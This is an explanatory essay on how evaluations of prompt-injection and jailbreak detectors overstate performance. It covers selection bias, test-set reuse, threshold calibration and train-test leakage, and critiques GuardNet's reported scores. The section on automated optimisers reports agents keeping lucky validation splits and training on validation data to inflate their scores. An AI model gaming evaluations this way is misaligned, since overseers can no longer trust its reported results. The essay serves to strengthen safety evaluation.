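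Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured the effect on 13 standard data sets. Tuning just two settings on all the data before cross-validation gave a lower error rate on every data set than repeating the tuning in each round. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, often as large as the gap between competing methods. When they applied a second shortcut to only one of three similar classifiers, it appeared significantly better than the other two, but the differences were not significant when they applied the shortcut to all three.

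Cawley and Talbot also showed that selection can harm the classifier itself. As they tuned on 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 examples each, the estimated error kept falling, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise.

### How results feed back into a classifier

In the twelve-version example, developers used the 50 attacks only to rank finished versions. The bias is larger when they read individual mistakes and change the classifier to correct them. Suppose a classifier misses 10 of 50 attacks, and a developer writes ten rules that each match the exact wording of one missed attack. Recall on the set rises from 80% to 100%, while recall on new attacks stays at 80%. With 1,000 attacks and 200 such rules, the bias would still be 20 points, so the formula for selection bias doesn't apply. A broader rule would catch some new attacks too, but the original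 set can no longer measure how many.

Threshold sweeps and checkpoint choice are forms of selection. A checkpoint is a copy of the classifier saved during training, and developers often keep the one with the best validation score. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, each sweep tries 501 thresholds between 0 and 1 and keeps the one with the highest F1. Neighbouring thresholds give almost the same decisions, and a set of 50 examples allows at most 51 different outcomes, so a sweep compares far fewer than 501 independent versions. The benchmark sweeps on a validation split and then freezes the threshold for the test split, which avoids reporting the inflated maximum.

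Editing a prompt can involve both fitting and selection. If the classifier is a language model with written instructions, a developer can read its mistakes, rewrite the instructions to fix them, and keep the new text if the score improves. Anthropic did something similar when it tuned the first stage of auto mode on the same 52 overeager actions for which it reports results.

Hu and Tang measured the resulting bias in an automated version of this process. Qwen language models were given four of their own failures and wrote four new versions of the instructions. The best version replaced the current one if it scored higher on a selection set, which stayed the same throughout each run. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 separate examples. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting banking queries and solving school mathematics problems. In a pre-registered study, the final score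 on the selection set was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection examples, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

Most of the edits made the instructions worse. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the separate examples, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round were real improvements. Keeping an edit only if it appears to help makes the bias larger when most edits are harmful. An edit that truly lowers accuracy by one standard error has a 16% chance of appearing to help, and when it does, its measured gain exceeds its true effect by 1.53 standard errors on average. A developer could accept several such edits in a row and record a gain each time while the classifier got worse. Reusing one selection set makes this less likely, because a current version that won partly by luck is harder to beat on the same examples, but it can also block real improvements.

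Relabelling introduces bias if developers check only the classifier's apparent mistakes. Take the invented evaluation from the first section, with 36 of 40 attacks caught and 10 false alarms on 200 benign requests. Suppose six of the "benign" requests are really attacks, and the classifier flagged five of them and passed one. Reviewers who check only the false alarms will relabel the five flagged requests as caught attacks, and the miss rate will fall from 4 in 40 (10%) to 4 in 45 (8.9%). Checking every label would also reveal the sixth attack, which the classifier missed, and raise the miss rate to 5 in 46 (10.9%).

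Adding training data can improve a classifier as well as bias its score. When Addagada added examples to address Semalith's weakness on Mosscap, the classifier may have learned to recognise that kind of attack in general. The more closely new training examples resemble particular test items, the less of the measured gain will carry over to new attacks.

### GuardNet

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) documents many of these steps for one classifier, including details that most reports leave out. The classifier averages the scores of three small neural networks to detect prompt injections and jailbreaks. The team guided its development with a test of 50 prompts written by a language model. They call this test a feasibility probe, state that it is too small to support claims of statistical significance, and acknowledge that the prompts may repeat publicly known attacks.

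The paper doesn't give the number of attacks among the 50 prompts, but it can be worked out from the results. One version, E2, has an F1 of 0.7755 and a false-alarm rate of 33%, and the only split that matches both figures is 20 attacks and 30 benign prompts. The other F1 scores can then be converted into counts.

| Version | F1 on 50 prompts | Attacks caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
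| v3 | 0.872 | 17 | 2 |
| v4 | 0.739 | 17 | 9 |
| v8 | 0.837 | 18 | 5 |
| v9 | 0.809 | 19 | 8 |
| E2 | 0.776 | 19 | 10 |
| E2′ | 0.872 | 17 | 2 |
| E (final) | 0.923 | 18 | 1 |

The team used these results to guide the design, discarding E2 because of its false alarms and building later versions around v3, which raised few. The final version caught one more attack than E2′ and raised one fewer false alarm, a difference of only two decisions. The paper describes both as using the same three networks, averaging and threshold, so the reason for the difference is unclear. It also gives the final version's false-alarm rate as 10% (3 of 30), but with three false alarms, no number of caught attacks would give an F1 of 0.923.

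Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.65 increased the final version's F1 from 0.77 to 0.92, a larger effect than most of the redesigns had. A higher threshold cannot catch more attacks, so the classifier must have caught at least as many at 0.50 as the 18 it caught at 0.65. An F1 of 0.77 therefore implies 9 to 12 false alarms at 0.50, compared with 1 at 0.65. The entire gain came from the 8 to 11 benign prompts that scored between the two thresholds. Moving the threshold was probably sensible, but 0.92 is the highest F1 from a sweep of thresholds over the same 50 prompts. Neves and colleagues themselves warn that tuning a threshold on the final test set gives overly optimistic results.

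They also tested GuardNet on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, a public benchmark of harmful and benign requests. They call this test blind, and the F1 was 0.714. But a footnote shows that this score, too, is the maximum over all thresholds, reached at 0.80 instead of the chosen 0.65. At 0.80, GuardNet caught 85% of the harmful prompts and flagged 53% of the benign ones. An F1 of 0.714 fits these rates if there are 100 of each:

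2 × 85 / (2 × 85 + 53 + 15) = 0.714

With equal classes, a program that flags everything gets an F1 of 2 × 100 / (2 × 100 + 100), or 0.667, so GuardNet's best result is less than five points better than flagging everything. Version v3 scored exactly 0.667. The paper does not give the final version's F1 at the frozen threshold of 0.65, but it must lie between 0.60 and 0.71, because a threshold of 0.65 flags everything that 0.80 does and possibly more.

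The sweep also makes the comparison with other classifiers unreliable. A full sweep includes a threshold low enough to flag every prompt, so the maximum F1 on these prompts can't be below 0.667. But the table lists maximum scores of 0.000 and 0.137 for two competing detectors, which suggests that they did not get the same full sweep. Three versions also have scores on the blind set, JBB-Behaviors. If the team saw those scores before choosing the final version, the blind set was partly a development set.

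### Optimistic bias and distribution shift in GuardNet's results

GuardNet's F1 fell by 21 points between the two sets. Part of the drop is optimistic bias, the amount by which the first score exceeds what the same classifier would get on new prompts of the same kind. The rest comes from distribution shift, because JBB-Behaviors contains different kinds of prompts. Training overlap may also have raised the first score, if the language model reproduced attacks from GuardNet's training data.

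An F1 near 0.85 on the 50 prompts has a standard error of about 6 points. If the seven versions were equally good and their scores independent, choosing the best one would therefore inflate its F1 by roughly 8 points. Correlated scores or real differences between versions would reduce this bias. The threshold sweep adds to the bias, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap.

The false alarms are stronger evidence of a shift. At a threshold of 0.65, GuardNet flagged 1 of 30 benign prompts in the development set. On JBB-Behaviors, it flagged at least 53 of 100. Tuning on 30 prompts could hide an actual false-alarm rate of 10% or 15%, but is very unlikely to hide one above 50%. AUROC, which needs no threshold, also fell from 0.947 on the development set to 0.747 on JBB-Behaviors, a drop of about four standard errors. AUROC is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a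 random benign example. The team had seen a similar weakness earlier, when v3 had an F1 of about 0.65 on harmful requests from one source and about 0.95 on other sources.

The gap looks smaller than it is because the two sets have different class mixes. At the error rates measured on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 20 attacks and 30 benign prompts would give an F1 of about 0.64, which is 28 points below the development score.

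None of this measures the optimistic bias. To measure it, the team could generate new prompts by the same method, without using them in any decision, and score the frozen classifier on them. The drop in score from the original 50 prompts to the new ones would estimate the optimistic bias plus any effect of prompts copied into the first set but not the second. The further drop from the new prompts to JBB-Behaviors would estimate the effect of the shift.

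### Thresholds set on few benign examples

Developers can avoid some selection bias by setting the threshold from benign examples alone. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests three prompt-injection detectors, sets each detector's threshold so that 1% of ordinary benign prompts would exceed it, and keeps it fixed for every attack. Attack results therefore cannot influence the threshold, but it still depends on which benign prompts the developers happened to use.

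Suppose a developer wants a false-alarm rate of 5% and has 100 randomly sampled benign examples. A standard method sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score, so the threshold depends on a few unusual examples. The true false-alarm rate at that threshold follows a Beta(5, 96) distribution and has a 95% chance of being between 1.6% and 9.9%. With 500 examples, the threshold is the 25th-highest score and the range narrows to 3.3% to 7.1%.

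Sampling error in the threshold makes the miss rate more uncertain. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, tested a detector that flags a language model's answer when the model's confidence is low. They set the threshold on 500 benign examples. On one model, the detector missed 89 of 250 successful attacks, or 36%. With the threshold held fixed, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 29.7% to 41.9%. When they resampled both the benign and test examples and reset the threshold each time, the range was 25% to 50%, about twice as wide.

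They also held the test examples fixed and set the threshold on smaller random subsets of the 500 benign examples.

| Benign examples used for the threshold | 95% range of the false-alarm rate | 95% range of the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% to 9.5% | 22% to 95% |
| 100 | 3.2% to 8.2% | 24% to 64% |
| 200 | 5.0% to 7.5% | 26% to 52% |
| 300 | 5.0% to 7.0% | 28% to 46% |

The larger subsets overlap heavily, since all come from the same 500 examples, so the lower rows understate the uncertainty.

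In an earlier run with the same model, the same kind of attack and a threshold set on 100 other benign examples, the detector missed 76 of 114 attacks (67%). The fixed-threshold interval for that run is 57% to 75%, which does not overlap with the larger run's 30% to 42% and could mislead a reader into thinking the detector had changed. With the threshold resampled, the earlier run's range is 34% to 95%, and the two results are compatible.

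The narrower interval is correct for an operator who installs the detector with exactly the published threshold, provided the attacks did not influence that threshold. If the operator sets a new threshold on other benign data, the wider interval applies. For tuned prompts, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the score of the version that happened to win from the expected performance of the whole tuning procedure on fresh data.

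Both ranges assume that the benign examples resemble real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate on Dolly, a curated set of prompts, exceeded that rate on real users' prompts in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Sampling error could have raised the rate to about 9%, but most exceeded that too. For one detector, a threshold set on equally few prompts from real users produced a lower false-alarm rate than the Dolly threshold, so the small number of calibration prompts does not explain the problem.

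## How much bias repeated use of a set produces

The best-of-twelve calculation assumes that developers chose all twelve versions before scoring any of them. Usually they look at the scores and then decide what to build next. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, and in the worst case it produces a much larger bias than picking the best of a fixed list. The bias on large public benchmarks has been far smaller than the worst case, but some of the reasons do not apply to small safety sets.

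### Fixed versions and adaptive versions

Suppose developers fix k versions and then score them on n independent examples. For one version, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the score is off by more than ε to 2 × exp(−2ε²n). Adding up these probabilities for all k versions, as Blum and Hardt do in *The Ladder* (2015), a paper on competition leaderboards, gives at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives the margin that holds for every version at once:

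ε = √( ln(40k) / 2n )

This margin scales like √(log(k)/n), so it grows very slowly with the number of versions, k. With n = 50 examples, it is 25 percentage points for 12 versions and 33 points for 1,000. With 10,000 examples, it is 1.8 points for 12 versions and 2.3 points for 1,000.

When each version may depend on earlier scores, the bias can grow like √(k/n) instead. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, contrast the two rates, and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, notes that an analyst can actually reach the higher one on two-class problems. Blum and Hardt describe a simple way to do it on a set with hidden labels:

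1. Submit k random lists of labels.
2. Note the score of each list.
3. Discard every list that scores below 50%.
4. Submit the majority vote of the remaining lists.

Reversing the labels in the poor lists, instead of discarding those lists, makes the attack slightly stronger. Each list then agrees with the hidden labels on about 50% + 40%/√n of the examples, and the majority vote has an expected score of about Φ(0.8 × √(k/n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The next table compares this score with the result of reporting the best of k random lists, with a true accuracy of 50% throughout.

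| Lists scored (k) | Best list, n = 50 | Majority vote, n = 50 | Best list, n = 10,000 | Majority vote, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 62% | 65% | 50.8% | 51.1% |
| 100 | 68% | 87% | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| 1,000 | 73% | nearly 100% | 51.6% | 60.0% |

Only the last submission depends on earlier results, so a single adaptive step is enough to produce this bias. Few developers would attack their own test set, but Mania and colleagues point out that the attack resembles the ordinary practice of combining the models that scored best.

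The worst case is so much worse because scores carry information about the set. A score on n examples can take n + 1 values, so after k − 1 scores there are up to (n + 1)^(k−1) different versions a developer might submit next. The margin has to cover all of them. For twelve adaptive versions, replacing k with that number raises the margin from 1.8 to 7.2 points with 10,000 examples. With 50 examples, the margin rises from 25 to 69 points, which guarantees almost nothing.

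Collecting a fresh set for each decision would avoid the problem, but Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) note in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that this is expensive. Splitting a set of fifty attacks among twelve decisions would leave about four for each.

### Random labels that looked predictable

A simulation in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* demonstrates the effect on sets that most evaluators would consider large. The training set and the holdout set each have 10,000 data points. Every point has 10,000 attributes drawn from a normal distribution and a label chosen at random, so no classifier can truly do better than 50%. The simulated analyst follows a procedure that looks careful:

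1. Measure each attribute's correlation with the label on both sets.
2. Keep the attributes whose correlations have the same sign on both sets and are at least one standard deviation from zero on each.
3. Choose up to 500 of these with the strongest correlations on the training set.
4. Add up the chosen attributes, each with the sign of its correlation, and predict the label from the sign of the total.

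With 500 attributes, the reported accuracy was over 63%, averaged over 100 runs. On fresh data it was 50%.

The size of the bias follows from the design. About 5% of the attributes, or 500, pass the second step by chance. On the holdout set, each of these has a chance correlation of about 1.53 standard deviations, or 0.015. Adding all 500 gives an expected accuracy of Φ(1.53 × √(500/10,000)), which is 63%. With 50 examples instead of 10,000, three such attributes would be enough to reach that accuracy.

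The usual checks, a confidence interval and a comparison of the two sets, would not have caught the error. The 95% confidence interval around 63% extends only about one point on each side. Accuracy was also over 63% on the training set, because the analyst had used both sets to choose the attributes and so biased both by the same amount.

### Thresholdout and the Ladder

If the damage comes from what scores reveal, one remedy is to reveal less. Thresholdout, from the same paper as the simulation, puts a program between the developer and the holdout set. For each version the developer submits, the program does the following:

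1. It scores the version on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as 4 points, to which it has added random noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training score. The developer learns only that the two scores are close.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
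5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise ensures that no single holdout example has much influence on the answers. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points reported accuracies within about 4 points of the truth. In a second simulation, 20 of the attributes were truly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competitions, is simpler. It stores the lowest error rate released so far. If a new submission's error rate is lower by more than a set step, the Ladder releases the new rate, rounded, and stores it. Otherwise it repeats the old figure, so the developer learns only that the submission did not improve enough. An error rate can fall by a full step only a limited number of times, which keeps the number of possible sequences of released figures small. The worst-case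 error grows like the cube root of log(kn)/n, so it depends on the logarithm of the number of submissions rather than the square root of that number.

Blum and Hardt ran the majority-vote attack against a leaderboard based on 4,000 labels. The reported error soon fell far below the true 50% under Kaggle's ordinary scoring, but stayed within the range expected from chance under the Ladder. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the Ladder ranked the top teams almost as Kaggle had. The Ladder protects less well if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company gains a similar advantage if it submits several variants under different names and publicises the best one.

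### Applying these methods to 50 attacks

Neither method helps much with 50 attacks. For Thresholdout, the theorem's formula requires about a million holdout examples to answer 12 queries, of which at most one overfits, to within 10 points with 95% confidence. The paper says its proven settings are not meant for direct use, but the practical settings fail too. With 50 attacks and a true recall of 80%, the holdout score differs from the true value by more than the 4-point threshold about 38% of the time, so chance alone would soon use up the budget. Raising the threshold to 11 points would prevent most of these false triggers, but Thresholdout could then return a training score that is 11 points too high.

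The Ladder performs a little better. Blum and Hardt's parameter-free version sets the step from the number of examples on which two versions disagree. If twelve equally good versions each have a recall of 80% and make independent mistakes, any two will disagree on about 16 of the 50 attacks. A new version must then catch more than four extra attacks before the Ladder releases its score. By a normal approximation, the final score is still about 7 points too high on average, compared with 9 points without the Ladder. Some bias remains because the Ladder limits how much developers learn but still releases the score of a version that did well by luck.

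Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, describe a variant that reveals even less. It returns one bit per submission, indicating whether the version beat the best so far. With 5,000 examples, up to 50 submissions and up to seven improvements, the 95% margin is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. The margin is proportional to 1/√n, so with 50 examples the two margins would be 24 and 47 points. A sharper formula for high accuracies narrows such margins by at most about half.

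A pass-or-fail answer makes better use of a small set. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes telling developers only whether a version meets a preset standard, and stopping after one or a few passes. If testing stops at the first pass, every earlier answer was "fail", so a developer could in principle have written down in advance which version to try after each failure. The versions therefore count as a fixed list, even though the developer chose them one at a time, and a simple correction for the number of versions is valid.

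Suppose developers want to claim that recall exceeds 80%, with at most a 5% risk of error. If they test a single version on 50 attacks, it must catch at least 45, because a version with a recall of exactly 80% would do so 4.8% of the time. If they may try twelve versions, the risk for each must be below 5%/12, or 0.42%, which raises the pass mark to 48. A version with a true recall of 95% would then pass only 54% of the time, down from 96% with a pass mark of 45.

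The correction may not be sufficient if developers see exact scores, because later versions can then depend on much more than a string of failures. All these methods also assume that developers cannot see the examples. Most safety teams can read every attack in their development set and know that the correct label for each one is "harmful". They can fit the set without using its scores, as in the earlier example of ten rules that match ten missed attacks.

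### ImageNet and Kaggle

Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence that reuse leads to overfitting. Later, larger studies found much less overfitting than the theory had led people to expect.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could and collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set.

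The pattern across models suggests that overfitting did not cause these drops. If researchers had been overfitting to the old test images, later models would have gained less on the new sets than on the old ones. Instead, each point gained on the old set corresponded to a gain of 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set, and the ranking of models barely changed.

Recht and colleagues attribute the drops mainly to slightly harder images. For ImageNet, paid workers selected the images that matched each label. When the researchers used the images that workers selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. With images matched to the original selection rates, it was 11.8 points lower. The study cannot exclude a bias that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount, because such a bias would not change the ranking or the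 slope. Detecting it would take new images drawn at random from the same source as the old ones.

Kaggle usually splits a competition's test set at random into a public part and a private part. Entrants see their public scores during the competition, and the private scores decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compares the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was within 2 points and as likely to be negative as positive. The paper also examines the top 10% of submissions by public score, because averages over all submissions can hide bias among the winners. This group showed more signs of overfitting, but the effects were typically below 1 point.

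These results show that the worst case does not describe normal practice. The most popular of these competitions had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples. If the entrants had pooled their submissions in a majority-vote attack, they could have raised the score of random guesses from 50% to about 62%.

But five accuracy competitions had larger gaps, and Roelofs and colleagues set them aside as outliers. One had a public test set of 90 examples, and two had private test sets of 100 and 209. A fourth had about 4,000 examples from only seven people, so its effective sample size was probably small. The fifth did not split its data at random. The researchers doubt that adaptive reuse caused these gaps, which were smaller among the very best submissions. Small sets also produce large gaps by chance. Even so, the reassuring conclusion leaves out the competitions that most resemble safety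 evaluations. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting.

### Which explanations apply to small safety sets

Selection bias shrinks as the evaluation set grows. Choosing the best of twelve independent versions, each with a true accuracy of 80%, inflates the score by about 9 points on 50 examples but by only 0.3 points on 50,000, the size of the ImageNet set. Selection bias would therefore be hard to detect on ImageNet, even if researchers had chosen their models in the same way that biases a small set.

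Mania and colleagues offer a second explanation, that models tend to make the same mistakes. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent, which gives a correlation of about 0.6. Similarity probably reduces the bias for safety teams too, since successive versions of one classifier often have even more in common. At a correlation of 0.6, the best-of-twelve bias on 50 attacks falls from about 9 points to about 6.

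However, similarity between models cannot make up for a very small set. Mania and colleagues calculate that 50,000 examples are enough to evaluate 257,397 fixed models to within 1 point, even without allowing for similarity. By the same method, 50 attacks are enough to evaluate only one model with 80% recall to within 10 points.

According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), the number of queries needed to produce a given bias can grow in proportion to the number of classes, because more classes make the hidden labels harder to guess. A safety classifier that only separates harmful from benign has two classes, compared with ImageNet's 1,000, so it has the least protection against this bias.

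Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers' habits also protect benchmarks. Researchers who pay attention only to results that clearly beat the previous best are in effect running the Ladder. And if they train every model on the same data with similar methods, few of the possible models are tailored to the test set. Safety developers lose much of this protection when they read missed attacks and then write rules or training examples to match them. They lose the rest if they accept a version for catching one more attack out of 50. GuardNet's final version beat its nearest rivals by two decisions.

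### Automated optimisers

AI agents can now make hundreds of attempts in the time a person needs for a few. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that spent up to 72 hours on each of 30 Kaggle competitions. When the agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores, their average percentile rank on the competition leaderboards was 56.8% after 24 hours and had not improved by 72 hours. In the other setup, a separate program scored every attempt on the same hidden labels, and the final choice was based on another hidden set. The average rank then rose from 71.8% at 24 hours to 76.0% at 72 hours.

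Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier stagnation came from noisy evaluation, not from memorising data. Agents had kept solutions that benefited from a lucky split, and in some cases a bug produced perfect validation scores. With fixed scoring, choosing the final solution on the unseen set instead of the set that had guided the search made little difference. This is only slightly reassuring to someone reading the scores, because the winner's curse inflates them even without memorisation.

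*FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, defines both a signed and an absolute gap between validation and test scores, and reports the absolute gap in its main results. The absolute gap is positive whichever score is higher, so random noise alone makes it positive. Only the signed gap, averaged over many tasks, can reveal a consistent optimistic bias.

Bertran and colleagues ran Claude agents on eight machine-learning tasks, with up to several hundred attempts on each. The validation and holdout scores stayed close throughout. In the runs with one-bit feedback, the gaps on the five classification tasks were at most 1.9 points, and on all eight tasks the agents did about as well as those that saw full scores. Bertran and colleagues attribute this to successful strategies being short. Fresh agents that received only the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens (a few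 words or abbreviations) came close to the original score or beat it in 38 of 41 cases. A description that short can hold little detail about the validation set.

Every validation set in those runs had at least 5,000 examples, and the agents could not see the examples. In a separate stress test, the agents could read the validation examples and had instructions to maximise the validation score at all costs. Some tasks also had smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels. Of the 102 improvements that Bertran and colleagues checked, 38 had a validation score more than 10% better than the holdout score, often because the agents had trained on the validation data. Safety developers can often read their validation examples too, although they rarely train on them on purpose.

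Hu and Tang's measurements of their automated prompt optimiser are the most relevant for small sets. Its scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection examples. If that bias is proportional to 1/√n, which roughly fits their results with 256 examples, the same process on 50 examples would inflate the score by about 7 to 11 points.

Short descriptions may also help detect overfitting. In the stress test, fresh agents received descriptions of up to 128 tokens and tried to reproduce each result without the validation data. They fell more than 5% short in all 38 overfitted cases and in 6 of the other 64. A safety team could similarly have an agent rebuild a classifier from its training data and a short summary of the method. On 50 attacks, however, a 5% shortfall from a recall of 80% is only two attacks, and two equally good classifiers will often differ by that much.

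## Keeping a holdout separate from development

A holdout gives a fair error rate only if its examples played no part in building the classifier. Developers can use a holdout indirectly, by reacting to its scores, or directly, by training on its examples or close variants of them. Direct use often happens by accident, because teams assemble training data from many public collections and may not know which ones contain the test attacks.

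### What "disjoint" means for text

A holdout can have no prompts in common with the development set and still overlap with it, because two prompts can share no words and still be the same attack in two languages. Evaluators who call a holdout disjoint should therefore state what they counted as overlap.

| What the two sides must not share | How to check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | Compare hashes (short fingerprints computed from each text) | A copy with one changed character |
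| Near-copies | Look for shared runs of words, or compare embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) | Paraphrases, or related texts just below the similarity cut-off |
| Attack templates | Record the template behind each example and keep each template on one side | Templates nobody recorded, such as a jailbreak copied from a forum |
| Translations | Label each translation with its original, or translate everything into one language before comparing | Loose translations of unrecorded originals |
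| Sources or authors | Keep each dataset, or each author's attacks, on one side | Datasets that copied from each other or used the same methods |

The last level is necessary only for stronger claims. A team can test on a known source if it claims only that its classifier catches new prompts from that source. To claim that the classifier also catches attacks from new sources, the team needs to test it on sources it has never seen.

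Even established benchmarks can have test sets that contain exact copies of training examples. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examines the UCR Archive, a collection of 128 time-series datasets. In 17 of them, at least one test series is identical to a training series, and in one dataset this affects 37% of the test set. Another 24 split data from shared sources incorrectly, for example by putting recordings of the same people in both the training and test sets. For 65 datasets, the information needed to check the sources is missing, which is a reason to record where each example came from when collecting it.

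A hash check can miss near-duplicates. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) shuffles together nine public collections of attacks and harmless prompts, divides them into training, validation and test sets, and uses hashes to confirm that no text appears in more than one set. The same jailbreak template could still appear in two sets with a different request inside it, so the paper also uses a separate split that keeps each collection within a single set.

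*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) checks a guard's training data for word sequences shared with two benchmarks. It finds no shared sequences of ten words and concludes that the guard's results reflect generalisation, not memorisation. The check shows only that the training data contains no long verbatim passages from the benchmarks, since it would miss a near-copy of an attack with every ninth word changed.

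*StepGuard* (2026) uses embeddings to measure overlap between training and test instructions. For at least 99.7% of test instructions, the closest training instruction has a similarity below 0.90. The paper acknowledges that similarity alone cannot show whether overlap affects performance, so it also tests a version of its guard trained on filtered data. That version's scores are not consistently lower.

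A couple of dozen stray examples in the training data can turn a test of unfamiliar attacks into a test of familiar ones. The classifier in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* scored 75.5% when its training data lacked three types of attack. Adding 24 examples of two of those types raised its score on the relevant part of the test from 66.7% to 96.5%.

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard to detect product descriptions that attackers have altered so that an AI shopping assistant recommends them. The paper divides 345 shopping queries into training, development and test parts, with no query in more than one part. With equal numbers of altered and clean descriptions, the guard's average F1 on the test part was 96.9%. But every part contains all seven attack methods, one of which adds the same block of instructions to each description. The result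 is therefore good evidence that the guard detects these seven methods on new products, but little evidence about how well it detects other methods. Training on six methods and testing on the seventh, for each method in turn, would measure how well the guard detects a method it wasn't trained on.

When evaluators know which examples are related, they can easily keep them in the same split. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which tests whether AI tutors give in to mistaken students, has 360 families of questions with nine variants each. It assigns 108 whole families to development and 252 to the test.

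### Leaving out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much a classifier's scores depend on having trained on data from the same source as the test data. The benchmark contains about 105,000 examples from 18 datasets, and 47% of the examples are malicious. The classifiers are linear probes, simple models that read a language model's internal activations as it processes a prompt.

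The main measure is AUC (called AUROC in GuardNet's results), the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and one point means a difference of 0.01.

Ordinary cross-validation mixes examples from all the datasets, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the classifier trains on all datasets but one and scores the one left out. Fomin merged two datasets that test the same attack, repeated this procedure for each dataset, and calculated one AUC from all the predictions.

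| Language model the probe reads | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Cross-validation gave an AUC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than leaving out whole datasets. (For the last model, the two AUCs actually differ by 16.9 points.) Official test sets did not reveal the problem. The Llama probe had an AUC of 0.997 on the official test sets from six of the datasets, because the same datasets had supplied training examples. On Jayavibhav, one of the six, its accuracy was 94.5% on the official test set and 69.1% when the whole dataset was left out, though the two figures come from different samples.

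The gap may arise because a probe can learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Eleven of the 17 merged datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognising one of them reveals the label. A separate classifier identified an example's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. But removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

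The cross-validated AUC of 0.996 is a reasonable estimate for new examples from the same datasets, so most of the gap comes from distribution shift rather than optimistic bias. Presenting it as the performance to expect on attacks from other sources is a mistake.

The large number of examples also makes the results look more precise than they are. Fomin reports a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the Llama probe's AUC, based on 105,034 examples. For a claim about a new dataset, the relevant sample size is 17, the number of datasets, and accuracy ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench to 99.6% on Dolly. Counting each dataset as one observation gives the average accuracy of 80.6% a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 89%, while treating all the examples as independent would give a margin of only 0.2 points.

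Leave-one-dataset-out scores can still be too favourable:

- Fomin found that 10.5% of examples, all benign, had exact copies in another dataset. Leaving out one dataset does not remove the copies in the others. The Gate AI evaluation, which *Confidently Wrong* describes, also removes duplicates across datasets.
- Related datasets remain in training. The probe's accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of plainly harmful requests, was 71.1% when Fomin left out one at a time and 44.6% when both were missing.
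- Fomin chose which layer of each language model to read partly by leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, so some selection bias may remain.

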